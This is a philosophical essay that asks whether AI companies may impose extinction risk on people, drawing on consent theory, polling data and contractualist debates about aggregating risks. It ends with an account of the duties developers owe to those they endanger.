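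Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious patient. Any well-informed person who cared only about her own survival would prefer the company's plan in Gamble, so the company could claim the hypothetical consent of nearly everyone. But unlike the unconscious patient, humanity can be asked, and hypothetical consent is not enough when people can be asked. Even if your neighbour would have lent you his car, you may not take it without asking when he is at home.

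Wong adds that an appeal to hypothetical consent may be redundant. If a plan is acceptable because rational people would agree to it under fair conditions, then the fairness of those conditions is what justifies it. People may also disagree about what the fair conditions are. Wong thinks this is especially likely with geoengineering, which could change what it means to live well. Superhuman AI could change that even more. A monk and an engineer who hopes to live for a thousand years might both be rational and still not accept the same terms.

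### Consent through a vote

Häggström says that companies need democratically legitimate collective consent from the population to go ahead, even if their systems never kill anyone, because their plans would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. Such consent would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who are well informed about it, and he saw neither in August 2025.

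American politics has since moved somewhat closer to meeting his first condition. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets rules, and to ban superintelligent systems, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Data centres have become an issue in major races before the November midterm elections, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), though a dispute about where to put a data centre is not a vote on the risk of extinction. The second condition is further from being met. When Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do, only 24 percent scored well, and just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive humans.

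A company that won't wait for an election could still consult people beyond its own board. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes that anyone facing a decision with some risk of disaster should seek the broadest legitimate authority possible. Ideally this would include people outside the United States and some measure of public opinion, and at the very least it should include people without a conflict of interest. He complains that under OpenAI's safety framework the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a system was safe enough to deploy, and could overrule the company's own advisory group. His proposal is much easier to follow than a consent requirement, but it's weaker, since a company can consult people and then ignore them.

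Whether a vote counts as consent depends partly on one's view of democracy. Wong observes that people who think everyone affected should take part in a decision will demand explicit consent, while those who are satisfied with elected representatives may accept less. He describes a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer to require political legitimacy for geoengineering instead of consent. They consider a decision legitimate if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. If exposing someone to a 5 percent risk of death from AI violates her rights, an institution that respects rights can't permit it, however people vote.

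Suppose that 60 percent of voters accept a 5 percent risk of extinction for a good chance of curing ageing, and 40 percent vote against. Majorities often make decisions that lead to deaths, such as raising the speed limit, and some of the people who die voted no. But a majority may not vote to take one man's kidneys, even to save several others. The AI vote is more like the speed limit vote, because the winners share the danger and everyone has to live under the same decision. However, people who lose the speed limit vote can campaign to lower the limit again. If AI kills everyone or permanently takes control, the 40 percent will have no chance to reverse the decision at a later election, and that chance is one of the main reasons for accepting defeat in a vote.

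### People without a vote

*The Ethics of Geoengineering*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Dale Jamieson, presents his argument that a decision to change the climate deliberately is permissible only if it represents all the people of the world. An American election would not meet this standard, because it would leave out about 96 percent of the world's population. On this view, changing the climate of poor countries without their consent would be wrong even if they benefited, though according to the notes, a democratic procedure for such a decision would be very difficult to design.

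If Jamieson is right, American voters can't authorise a company to endanger Kenyans, however large the majority, but they could still tell the company to stop. Kenyans have a claim against Americans who expose them to a grave risk, but it's much less clear that Americans owe it to them to build AI. So a national vote can do more to justify restraint than to justify going ahead.

Children can't consent either, so adults have to decide for them. A mother may agree to a dangerous operation if her son needs it, but she may not risk his life to satisfy her curiosity or cure her own illness. A vote by adults is therefore a poor guide to what risks children may be exposed to. A ninety-year-old with cancer might sensibly accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of a cure, whereas a healthy child has decades to lose and has time to wait for a safer system.

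The evidence is mixed on whether younger people are more cautious. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. But in Bryson Gillette's survey, the adults most willing to see superhuman AI developed were disproportionately young.

People who don't exist yet raise a different difficulty, because nobody can ask for their consent, and if AI kills everyone, they will never exist. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that appeals to the consent of future generations rest on philosophical confusion and give no reason to restrict genetic engineering that parents pass on to their descendants. The same seems true of AI, so neither supporters nor opponents of restricting it can appeal to the consent of future people. Those who will live under a permanently disempowered humanity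 may still have claims against whoever caused this, but these claims would be about how badly their lives go and would have little to do with whether they consented.

### What people accept

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)). Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". The early signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers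 and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

The second condition requires collective consent. Even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe, the signatories would keep the ban until the public wanted superintelligence. But they don't define "strong" or specify whether the public means Americans or everyone. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" and claimed that the institute had asked, but the poll it had released covered only American adults.

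Bryson Gillette conducted that poll online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that proponents expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. Asked how it should be developed, 64 percent said either never or only once developers can show that it is safe and controllable, including 30 percent of all respondents who said never. Another 16 percent would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

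Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarised the results by saying that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible". Tegmark's figure seems to count everyone else as an opponent of a race, including people who would leave development to ordinary business and people who weren't sure. The 64 percent figure is a fairer summary.

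Other pollsters have found similar majorities with different questions. In the 2023 poll of 1,118 Americans that Vox reported, 63 percent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 69 percent favoured a conditional prohibition. When the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill in September 2026, 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Campaigners commissioned or published several of these polls, but news organisations have also found widespread unease. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow.

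Someone can oppose superintelligence without opposing AI in general. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults in September 2026. Most wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Respondents hoped for medical breakthroughs and thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Some might well accept a risk if they thought the alternative was a Chinese system.

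None of these polls could give the companies consent, even if most respondents sided with them. A woman who tells a pollster that she approves of heart surgery hasn't agreed to an operation. Consenting means giving someone permission, while a survey respondent only reports an opinion, often on a subject she has just read about for the first time. She also can't effectively refuse, since the company may carry on whatever she answers. Nor can the 2,000 Americans surveyed give permission for everyone else.

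Polls are more useful as evidence against claims of consent. If a company says that people have tacitly accepted the risk, or would accept it if they understood it, a large majority against it is a good reason to doubt the claim. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 72 percent of those who knew most about AI's current abilities wanted superhuman AI stopped or postponed until safe, compared with 49 percent of those who knew least. The better-informed group was also older and more educated, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference. But the result doesn't support the idea that people object only because they don't understand the technology.

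Companies also can't treat resignation as consent. Two-thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI, including many who didn't want it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who worries that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

### People who die waiting

Supporters of rapid development can argue that if companies need consent to build AI, perhaps they also need consent not to build it. If superhuman AI would cure cancer, each year of delay leaves people to die who could have lived, without their consent. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, and 58 percent called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

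Most deontologists would say that people need consent for what they do to others, but usually not for what they fail to do for them. A man needs a stranger's permission to take the stranger's kidney, even to save a dying patient, but he doesn't need the patient's permission to keep both of his own. Similarly, a company that scraps its AI project lets people die of disease, whereas a company that builds a system that kills everyone has killed them. A cancer patient may accept an experimental drug that could kill her, because she is risking her own life. She can't accept a risk on behalf of her neighbours, and no company can build superhuman AI for her without exposing them to it.

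This answer works better for a company that stops developing superhuman AI than for a government that forces it to stop. A bystander who doesn't throw a rope to a drowning man lets him die, but a bystander who holds back a woman about to throw one does something closer to killing. A government that bans superhuman AI prevents others from helping the sick, so it can't simply say that it is letting them die. It would have to argue that the help is itself dangerous. Most people would let the bystander stop the woman if she were about to save the drowning man by starting a machine that might kill everyone on the beach.

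The conflict is also smaller if other methods can cure the same diseases. Aguirre and several other signatories of the Statement want AI tools for science and medicine, and oppose only systems that surpass humans in general. If such tools work nearly as well, patients lose little from a ban on superintelligence. If they don't, people will die because of the ban, even if those who imposed it only allowed the deaths. A deontologist can distinguish doing harm from allowing it and still owe cancer patients a reason why they should wait.

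## Whether the risk can be justified to each person

If AI development is delayed, the benefit to the world as a whole may not give a cancer patient a reason to wait that she herself could accept. Contractualists such as Scanlon think we owe everyone such a reason, so they ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. To apply this test to AI, we have to know how strong each person's objection to a risk is, and whether many weak objections can outweigh a strong one.

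### Comparing objections one at a time

Scanlon's best-known example is Transmitter Room. During the World Cup final, a technician called Jones gets caught on exposed wires at a television station and suffers extremely painful shocks. You can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for several minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks you must free him, however many people are watching.

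*If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay from the think tank Rethink Priorities, shows how a contractualist reaches this verdict. Jones can reject the principle "do whatever helps the most people" because it would leave him in agony. A viewer might object to the principle "prevent serious harm even at the cost of minor inconvenience to many", but only because she would miss part of a match. Scanlon doesn't let the viewers add their objections together, because nobody would suffer the total.

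Scanlon thinks numbers can still matter. If you can save either one person or two others from death, he thinks you should save the two. Otherwise the second of them could complain that you had acted as if she weren't there.

Philosophers who reject aggregation altogether compare each person's claim with each competing claim, and satisfy the strongest. Those who accept partial aggregation add up weaker claims only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the claim it competes with. Suppose you can either save Nora's life or save a larger group from permanent paraplegia. On a partial view, you should save the group if it is large enough. But if the others would only get paper cuts, you should save Nora, however many of them there are.

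### Before and after the outcome

When nobody knows who will be harmed, contractualists disagree about whose objections to consider. Curran illustrates the disagreement in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* with the example of a pill. Without treatment, exactly one person in a group of a million will die of a disease, but nobody can tell who. The pill would protect them all, but it causes nausea, and each person would rather run a one-in-a-million risk of death than feel sick.

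An ex ante complaint depends on how an act changes a particular person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. All million people have an ex ante complaint against handing out the pill, and nobody has one against withholding it. Whoever turns out to be harmed has an ex post complaint. If nobody gets the pill, someone will certainly die, and her complaint outweighs the complaint of anyone the pill would make nauseous.

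Johann Frick defends the ex ante view. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) sets out one of his arguments. Suppose a vaccine is in a patient's interest even though it carries a minute risk of a lethal reaction. A doctor may give it to her, and may do the same for each further patient in the same position. But once the doctor has vaccinated millions, someone will almost certainly die, and an ex post contractualist has to say that at some point the programme became wrong.

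The ex ante view also has an unpleasant implication. If it is in everyone's interest to hold a lottery that picks one person for a deadly medical experiment, nobody has an ex ante complaint against it. Frick avoids this by requiring that each step be justifiable when it is taken. Once the lottery has picked someone, the doctors can't justify the experiment to her.

### Ten patients or a hundred million citizens

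*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) describes a choice between funding medicine and funding AI research. A philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten patients who will die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund AI security research in a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. The research would halve this risk, which would save 50 lives in expectation. That is 40 more than the treatment would save, so a consequentialist would fund the research.

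Curran uses Arthur's choice as a model for longtermism, the view that we should focus on improving the very long-term future. Most such efforts improve each future person's prospects only slightly but may affect trillions of people. She argues that Arthur must treat the patients whether we limit aggregation fully or partially, and whether we assess complaints ex ante or ex post.

On the ex ante view without aggregation, the patients' claims take priority. Each patient stands to gain almost a whole life, while each citizen stands to gain a one in two million chance of avoiding death, and the citizens can't combine their claims.

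A partial aggregationist could add up the citizens' claims if they were relevant to the patients'. To test this, Curran draws on Alex Voorhoeve's idea that people may give their own interests extra weight, but only up to a point. You may refuse to die for a stranger, but you may not let her die to avoid a sore throat. So a claim is relevant to a graver one only if you would be permitted to let someone else suffer the graver harm to avoid the lesser one yourself. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking across a road, and there is a very small chance that a car will appear and kill Harry if he crosses. He ought to cross. If so small a risk doesn't excuse him, Curran concludes, the citizens' small risks are irrelevant to the patients' deaths.

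Ex post views would be more favourable to AI research if each citizen faced a separate risk. Arthur could then expect about 50 more people to die without the research, and their complaints would outweigh the patients' complaints. But an AI catastrophe would kill either all 100 million citizens or nobody, so there is no likely outcome in which the research saves 50 people. Arthur must therefore discount each citizen's complaint against dying by 99.99995 percent, and no single discounted complaint can compete with a patient's complaint.

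Curran thinks the remaining view, ex post with partial aggregation, doesn't help either. Arthur can't tell the ten patients that he is letting them die so that others will live, because he is almost certain that their deaths will save nobody else. She thinks adding up the citizens' discounted complaints would disrespect the patients in the same way that adding up the viewers' annoyance would disrespect Jones.

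This step is the most disputable. The possibility of a fire justifies buying insurance, even for a homeowner who doesn't expect one. Curran could reply that the homeowner spends her own money for her own benefit, whereas Arthur would be trading some people's lives for others' safety. But governments make such trades whenever they fund flood defences instead of hospitals.

### When everyone shares one fate

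Steuwer reaches a related result with a series of cases about a comet that carries a deadly pathogen. The government can either stop the comet, which will cause Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, to lose a leg, or expose 40 million Californians to a one-in-40-million risk of death each. The first three cases come from Michael Otsuka.

- In Dust, the alternative will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that is.
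- In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel picks one Californian at random and kills that person.
- In Guns, each Californian has a separate gun aimed at them, with a one-in-40-million chance of firing. There is about a 63 percent chance that at least one person dies.
- In Gas, there is a one-in-40-million chance that a gas turns toxic and kills all 40 million.

The expected number of deaths is one in every version. If we consider only the risk to each named Californian, as Frick does, we should spare Bob's leg every time. Steuwer objects that in Dust someone is already doomed. That person has a full complaint against dying even though nobody knows who she is, so Bob should lose his leg. In Wheel nobody is doomed beforehand, so Steuwer would spare Bob. An ex post contractualist would protect the Californians in Wheel too, since the wheel is certain to kill someone.

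Extinction caused by AI would be like Gas. Since everyone lives or dies together, "the person who fares worst" faces exactly the same risk as any named person, so complaints are equally weak under ex ante and ex post contractualism. The choice between the two views matters more for lesser disasters. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills a random tenth of humanity. Each person's own risk is 0.1 percent, and their ex ante complaint is discounted accordingly. The ex post complaint of whoever would be among the victims is discounted only to 1 percent, so it is ten times as strong.

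Steuwer thinks ex post contractualists must permit the release of the gas, and he counts this against them because they aim to treat equal expected losses alike. The result seems even worse on a global scale. If the gas threatened all 8.3 billion people with the same probability, the expected number of deaths would be about 200. Yet each person's complaint would be no stronger than before, so Bob's leg would still take priority.

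### Replies, flight paths and volcanoes

One objection to Curran is that the risk from AI may be far greater than one in a million. She replies that the claims are weak because Arthur can do so little to reduce the risk, not because the risk itself is small. Even when the danger is great, we can rarely change the far future with any confidence, though she allows exceptions such as leaving money in trust for future people. She also allows that people who face a large risk may deserve extra priority because their prospects are so bad, in which case even a small reduction would count for more.

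Her reply is convincing about people who will live in ten thousand years but less convincing about AI, because many researchers who worry about extinction think it could happen within decades. Whether anyone can greatly reduce that risk is then a question about engineering and politics, and we can't settle it by pointing out that the far future is generally hard to predict.

Others have objected that Curran discounts complaints too early. If Arthur first asked whether a citizen's death is relevant to a patient's death, he would find that it is. He could then add up all 100 million complaints, discount the total, and fund the research. Curran answers with the example of a remote island with one inhabitant. A new flight path over the island would save many passengers a lot of time but create a tiny risk that a plane falls on him. If we compared his death with their convenience before discounting,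 no amount of convenience could justify the flight path. Steuwer describes a similar problem for rescues. Surely we should spare a million people from missing part of a World Cup match rather than remove a one-in-40-million risk to one person.

A more serious difficulty concerns ordinary public safety. In her companion chapter, Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05 percent chance of killing a city of 10 million people. The government can either remove the danger or pay for an expensive treatment that will save one man, Donald. Removing the danger would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but each resident's claim is very weak compared with Donald's. If contractualism requires the government to save Donald, many readers will take this as a reason to reject it.

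Curran suggests that a government should justify whole programmes rather than single projects. One volcano will probably never erupt, but a programme that covers enough volcanoes, floods and earthquakes will almost certainly save somebody, whose ex post complaint can match Donald's. She admits that a programme with a 70 percent chance of saving lives still produces a weaker claim than Donald's, unless one allows partial aggregation, and that a useless project could be justified by being added to a successful programme.

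She also suggests that earthquake engineering differs from efforts to shape the far future because engineers already know how to make buildings withstand earthquakes. They are only unsure when the next earthquake will come, and the more time passes, the more likely their work is to save someone. We don't know whether efforts to shape the far future work, and waiting doesn't make success more likely.

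AI safety work fits neither description well. Nobody has a proven method for controlling a superhuman system, so technical research resembles the efforts Curran distrusts. A well-enforced ban would be more like evacuating the city, since a system that nobody builds can't kill anyone. But volcanoes erupt repeatedly, whereas superhuman AI might never have harmed anybody, in which case even a permanent ban would save no lives.

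Curran thinks a plausible theory should forbid us to let one man die so that train passengers can arrive on time, but also allow us to address catastrophic risks. She suspects that no theory can consistently do both, though she doesn't insist that readers give up on the long-term future.

### Malaria nets

Rethink Priorities concludes from similar premises that if contractualists ought to give to charity at all, they should usually fund groups such as the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bed nets, before they fund work on existential risk.

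The argument has three steps. First, preventing a grave harm to a few people takes priority over preventing trivial harms to many, as in Transmitter Room. Second, reducing a large risk to a few people likewise takes priority over reducing small risks of the same harm to many. Suppose Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1 percent chance, and you can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation and helping Amy only half a life, but an ex ante contractualist would probably help Amy. Third, bed nets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than work on existential risk reduces anyone's.

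The third step depends on the figures, and Rethink Priorities concedes that AI could be an exception. If the chance of extinction is high enough and a donor can reduce it enough, even contractualism favors safety work. But the danger has to threaten people who are alive now, since any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist. The reduction may also be too small, since people who work on extinction often assume that an effort lowers the risk by only one part in 10,000.

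Commenters on the essay attacked the ex ante view itself. One imagined that you can shoot down only one of two missiles, the first of which will kill a man alone in a field and the second 1,000 random inhabitants of large cities. Each city-dweller's risk is tiny, so an ex ante contractualist must save the man, which the commenter found absurd. Steuwer's version of the ex ante view has a partial answer. If the second missile's course is already fixed, 1,000 particular people will die unless it is shot down, and their complaints count in full even though nobody can identify them. This answer doesn't work if chance will decide where the missile lands.

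Another commenter applied the argument to bed nets. In the commenter's example, Mary will die of a rare disease unless someone spends a billion dollars on a cure. That is about 3 dollars per American, and nobody's claim to keep 3 dollars is nearly as strong as Mary's claim to live. A net also costs about 3 dollars, so an ex ante contractualist should cure Mary rather than buy more than 300 million nets, even if the nets would save tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

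Bob Fischer, one of the essay's two writers, called the problem bad but not fatal. He argued that every moral theory has some terrible implications, so donors should look for choices that several theories support. He also pointed out that philanthropists choose from a short list of realistic options, which doesn't include Mary's cure. A commenter proposed treating every risk of death as relevant to every other, whatever the probabilities. This would restore the case for funding the nets, but also the case for funding AI safety, because donors could then add up billions of tiny reductions in the risk of extinction.

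### How much difference the work makes

Suppose a very large safety programme lowers each living person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate Rethink Priorities' concession. Each person's claim is worth 0.001 of a death averted, which is 2,000 times as much as a citizen's claim on Arthur. The programme would save 8.3 million lives in expectation.

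A commenter used 2023 figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell to estimate the benefit of a bed net. Malaria kills under 0.3 percent of people a year in most areas where the Against Malaria Foundation works, and a net lasts about two years, so a net that prevented every malaria death would lower a person's risk by at most 0.6 percentage points. If it prevents half of those deaths, the recipient's claim to a net is worth 0.003, three times as much as a claim to the AI programme. If it prevents a sixth, the two claims are equal.

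On these figures, a contractualist who rejects all aggregation would still choose the nets unless they worked rather badly. A partial aggregationist would probably choose the programme. It seems permissible to let a stranger run a 0.3 percent risk of death to avoid a 0.1 percent risk yourself. If it is, the weaker claims are relevant, and 8.3 billion people have them. The choice may also be less stark because, as another commenter noted, AMF could not use unlimited money, since at some point everyone who needs a net would have one.

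The result is very different for a single donor. Suppose the programme costs 10 billion dollars and every dollar contributes equally. A donation of 3,000 dollars lowers each person's risk by about 3 in 10 billion. The same money buys about 1,000 nets, and each recipient's claim to a net is ten million times as strong as anyone's claim to the safety donation. A consequentialist might still fund safety, because the donation would save about 2.5 lives in expectation. A contractualist who rejects aggregation could not, and a partial aggregationist would probably regard claims to the safety donation as irrelevant.

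If 3.3 million people each gave 3,000 dollars, they would jointly fund a programme that a partial aggregationist can justify to everyone, though, oddly, none of them could justify her own donation. Steuwer raises a similar objection to ex post contractualism. He imagines a chemical that would save every Californian from losing a finger but might kill someone. An ex post contractualist might forbid California to use it but allow each county to do so, because a death is likely in the state as a whole but unlikely in any one county. It is hard to believe that whether the policy is right depends on which level of government adopts it. Donors could avoid the problem by asking what they should do together, but then each needs some reason to expect that the others will contribute.

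### Being rescued and being endangered

Arthur, the donor and the government near the volcano are all deciding whom to help, and Curran says that she is criticising arguments from beneficence. A person who has only a weak claim on a stranger to fund safety research may still have a strong complaint against a company that endangers her.

Suppose a company has no dangerous rivals and its system has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. This harms each person's prospects over 100 million times as much as the 3,000-dollar donation improves them. A tiny risk does not entitle Harry to refuse to cross the road, but a one-in-twenty chance of dying surely does. By Curran's own test, then, a complaint against the company is relevant even to someone else's claim to be saved from certain death. It easily outweighs an investor's interest in profit or a customer's interest in better software. A contractualist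 can therefore consistently hold that a donor should buy bed nets and that the company should stop.

The difference comes partly from the numbers, but causing harm to people also seems harder to justify than failing to prevent it, as Rethink Priorities remarks. A donor who buys bed nets instead of funding AI safety can explain that others needed her help more. The company would have to explain why it created the danger. It can't say that it had to endanger the world to save someone, unless its system really would cure people who can't be cured otherwise.

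Contractualists have more trouble objecting to companies that each add only a little risk. If a company raises the risk of extinction by one in a million, each person's complaint is weak, and Gas suggests that one person's loss of a leg could outweigh it. A contractualist can reply that people may reject principles as well as single acts. A principle that lets any company add one in a million would also let thousands of companies do so, and everyone would bear the combined risk. This reply works if there would be thousands of companies, but if there is only one, a contractualist who won't aggregate complaints has little basis for objecting to the 8,300 expected deaths.

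### What people alive today could gain

A company could also argue that the people it endangers stand to gain more than they risk. Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest case for this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will soon die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

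He considers only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everyone's risk of dying in a given year falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch increases life expectancy when

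(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 percent. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would rise to nearly 99 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would fall to 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept such a risk when waiting would reduce it. In Bostrom's later models, safety improves over time, so waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe, but more people die of other causes in the meantime. The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it barely improves, there is usually little point in waiting. Bostrom expects especially fast progress once researchers can study the finished system, so for many settings he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing for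 some months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Häggström, who is 58 and might benefit from an early launch, calls such accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that totals of life-years leave out much of what ordinary people care about. A grandmother might turn down centuries of extra life if the bet also endangered her grandchildren. A defender replied that, all things considered, he didn't endorse this way of evaluating the choice, but thought it could be one part of a more complete view.

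For a contractualist, the argument's main weakness is that it relies on an average. A risk that improves the average person's prospects may worsen someone else's. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have reason to want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people do.

Suppose a 20-year-old has 60 years left without superintelligence and an 80-year-old has 8. These are assumptions, not figures from his paper. If success gives each of them 1,400 years, the 20-year-old gains life expectancy at any risk below about 96 percent and the 80-year-old at any risk below about 99 percent, so they barely disagree. If success adds only 20 years, the limits fall to 25 percent and 71 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, the 80-year-old's expectation would rise from 8 years to 14, while the 20-year-old's would fall from 60 to 40. The 20-year-old could reasonably reject the launch, since she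 would lose 20 expected years so that the other could gain 6.

At a risk of 10 percent, both women gain from a launch compared with never having superintelligence, even if success adds only 20 years to their lives. The younger woman might still prefer to wait. Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, success is worth 1,400 years, and she has a 99 percent chance of living through the delay, while the older woman has a 30 percent chance. Launching now gives each of them 1,260 expected years. Waiting gives the younger woman about 1,370 and the older woman about 420.

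The older woman therefore loses about 840 expected years if the company waits, while the younger woman loses about 110 if it launches now. If contractualists simply compare losses of life expectancy, the older woman has the stronger complaint and the company should launch, unless effective rejuvenation is very unlikely. An ex ante contractualist who measures complaints in life-years therefore can't assume that justifying a risk to each person favours caution.

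The younger woman has better replies. She can say that her next 60 years matter more to her than the centuries after them. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, but when he adjusts his models for this, the recommended delays grow only somewhat longer. She can also point out that if the launch goes wrong she will die at 20, whereas the older woman has already had 80 years. Many contractualists give extra weight to the complaints of people who would otherwise be worst off, and dying at 20 would leave her worse off than the older woman.

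The younger woman's most persuasive reply is that the older woman wants the company to save her by risking someone else's life. The older woman's greater need no more entitles her to this than a patient's need entitles him to a stranger's kidney. Anyone could reasonably reject a principle that let rescuers gamble with their life whenever someone else stood to gain more. This reply assumes that the company could wait and that the danger would then be smaller. If neither is true, the younger woman also does better if the company launches, and it is much harder for her to reject the gamble.

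## What AI developers owe to the people they endanger

Even if nobody can reasonably reject a gamble, whoever takes it still owes something to the people who bear the risk. Suppose Vera, a vet, keeps a tiger in her garden because no zoo will take it, and suppose this is a good enough reason. She still owes her neighbours things that a passer-by doesn't, because she brought the danger to them. AI developers have duties to the people they endanger for the same reason.

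Vera must take due care, which means building a good fence. Her reason for keeping the tiger may justify some risk to the neighbours, but not a risk she could easily remove. How much care she owes depends on how dangerous the animal is. A garden gate would be enough for a spaniel. Likewise, precautions that were adequate for one AI model may be careless for a more capable one.

If the neighbours doubt that the fence will hold, Vera has to show that it will, because she chose to keep the tiger and can inspect the fence, and they will suffer if she is wrong. If they had to prove that the fence was weak, she could win every argument by keeping them out of the garden. AI companies have similar control, because they decide who may examine their unreleased models.

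The tiger's owner must disclose what she knows about the danger. If she finds a loose latch on the cage, her neighbour won't know to keep his children indoors unless she tells him. She must warn him that the tiger might get out, but she needn't explain how to open the cage. Saunders writes that OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose millions of dollars in equity if they criticised the company, and kept these agreements secret from current staff. OpenAI took steps to undo this after the story came out. The agreements wronged the employees and could also have kept information about the danger from everyone else.

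Safety promises give people further claims against developers. Suppose Vera promised to give the tiger up if it ever learned to climb, and a neighbour therefore decided not to move away. Once the tiger can climb, she owes it to him to give the tiger up, even if she still trusts the fence. Saunders recalls that when OpenAI was drafting its rules on dangerous models, a senior executive asked him whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one at the highest risk level, "Critical". Saunders and others wanted the company to commit to not releasing models at the two highest levels unless it could lower the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. Such a promise is useful because it binds the company even when its leaders later think a release would be right. Whether a rival's behaviour can free a company from its promise is a separate question.

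If no fence can hold the tiger, Vera may not keep it, however hard she tries to build one. Inability often excuses people, as when a man who can't swim fails to rescue a drowning child, but it doesn't excuse Vera, because she can always protect her neighbours by not having a tiger. Likewise, an AI company that says nobody knows how to control a superhuman system has given a reason not to build one.

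Finally, if the tiger gets out, Vera has to catch it and pay for the damage. She owes this even if she took every reasonable precaution, just as the driver who justifiably smashes the farmer's gate has to pay for it.

### When repair is impossible

A neighbour may tolerate some risk to his chickens because he knows Vera will replace them. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, and if humanity survived but permanently lost control of its future, an AI developer probably could not restore what people had lost.

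Developers therefore can't rely on repair to make up for mistakes in their other duties. They have to prove safety before anything goes wrong, warn people while a warning is still useful, and stop when they have serious doubts instead of waiting for the first disaster. They also have to take small accidents more seriously than other industries do and learn from them, because nobody could learn from extinction the way aircraft engineers learn from a crash.

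An irreparable harm doesn't make every risk of it impermissible. We allow driving, even though nobody can compensate a dead pedestrian. But when a driver kills someone, other people can support the victim's family, hold the driver to account and redesign the road. Nobody could do any of this after extinction, which is a reason to demand much more care from AI developers than from drivers, though not to demand zero risk.

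### Why safety research isn't charity

A developer must study whether it can control its own models before it may build them, just as a haulage company must repair its brakes before it may use the road. This research is a gift only when it comes from someone who didn't create the danger, such as a charity.

A developer can therefore spend heavily on safety and still not have done enough. A haulage company that spends half its income on brakes still must not run its trucks if the brakes don't work.

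A company whose lorries have faulty brakes can't donate to a hospital instead of repairing them, even if the hospital saves more people than the lorries kill. A pedestrian could ask why it didn't do both. Similarly, an AI company can't treat the lives its medical software has saved as credit towards releasing a dangerous system.

A harder case involves the same people and the same kind of risk. Suppose a company's project raises everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and its donations to outside researchers lower that chance by two. Everyone is safer than if the company had done neither, but each person can still complain that the company could have made the donations without the project. The company in Gamble can answer this complaint because the same act creates one risk and removes another. A developer that appeals to benefits from its other activities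 would have to show that it couldn't have produced them without creating the danger.

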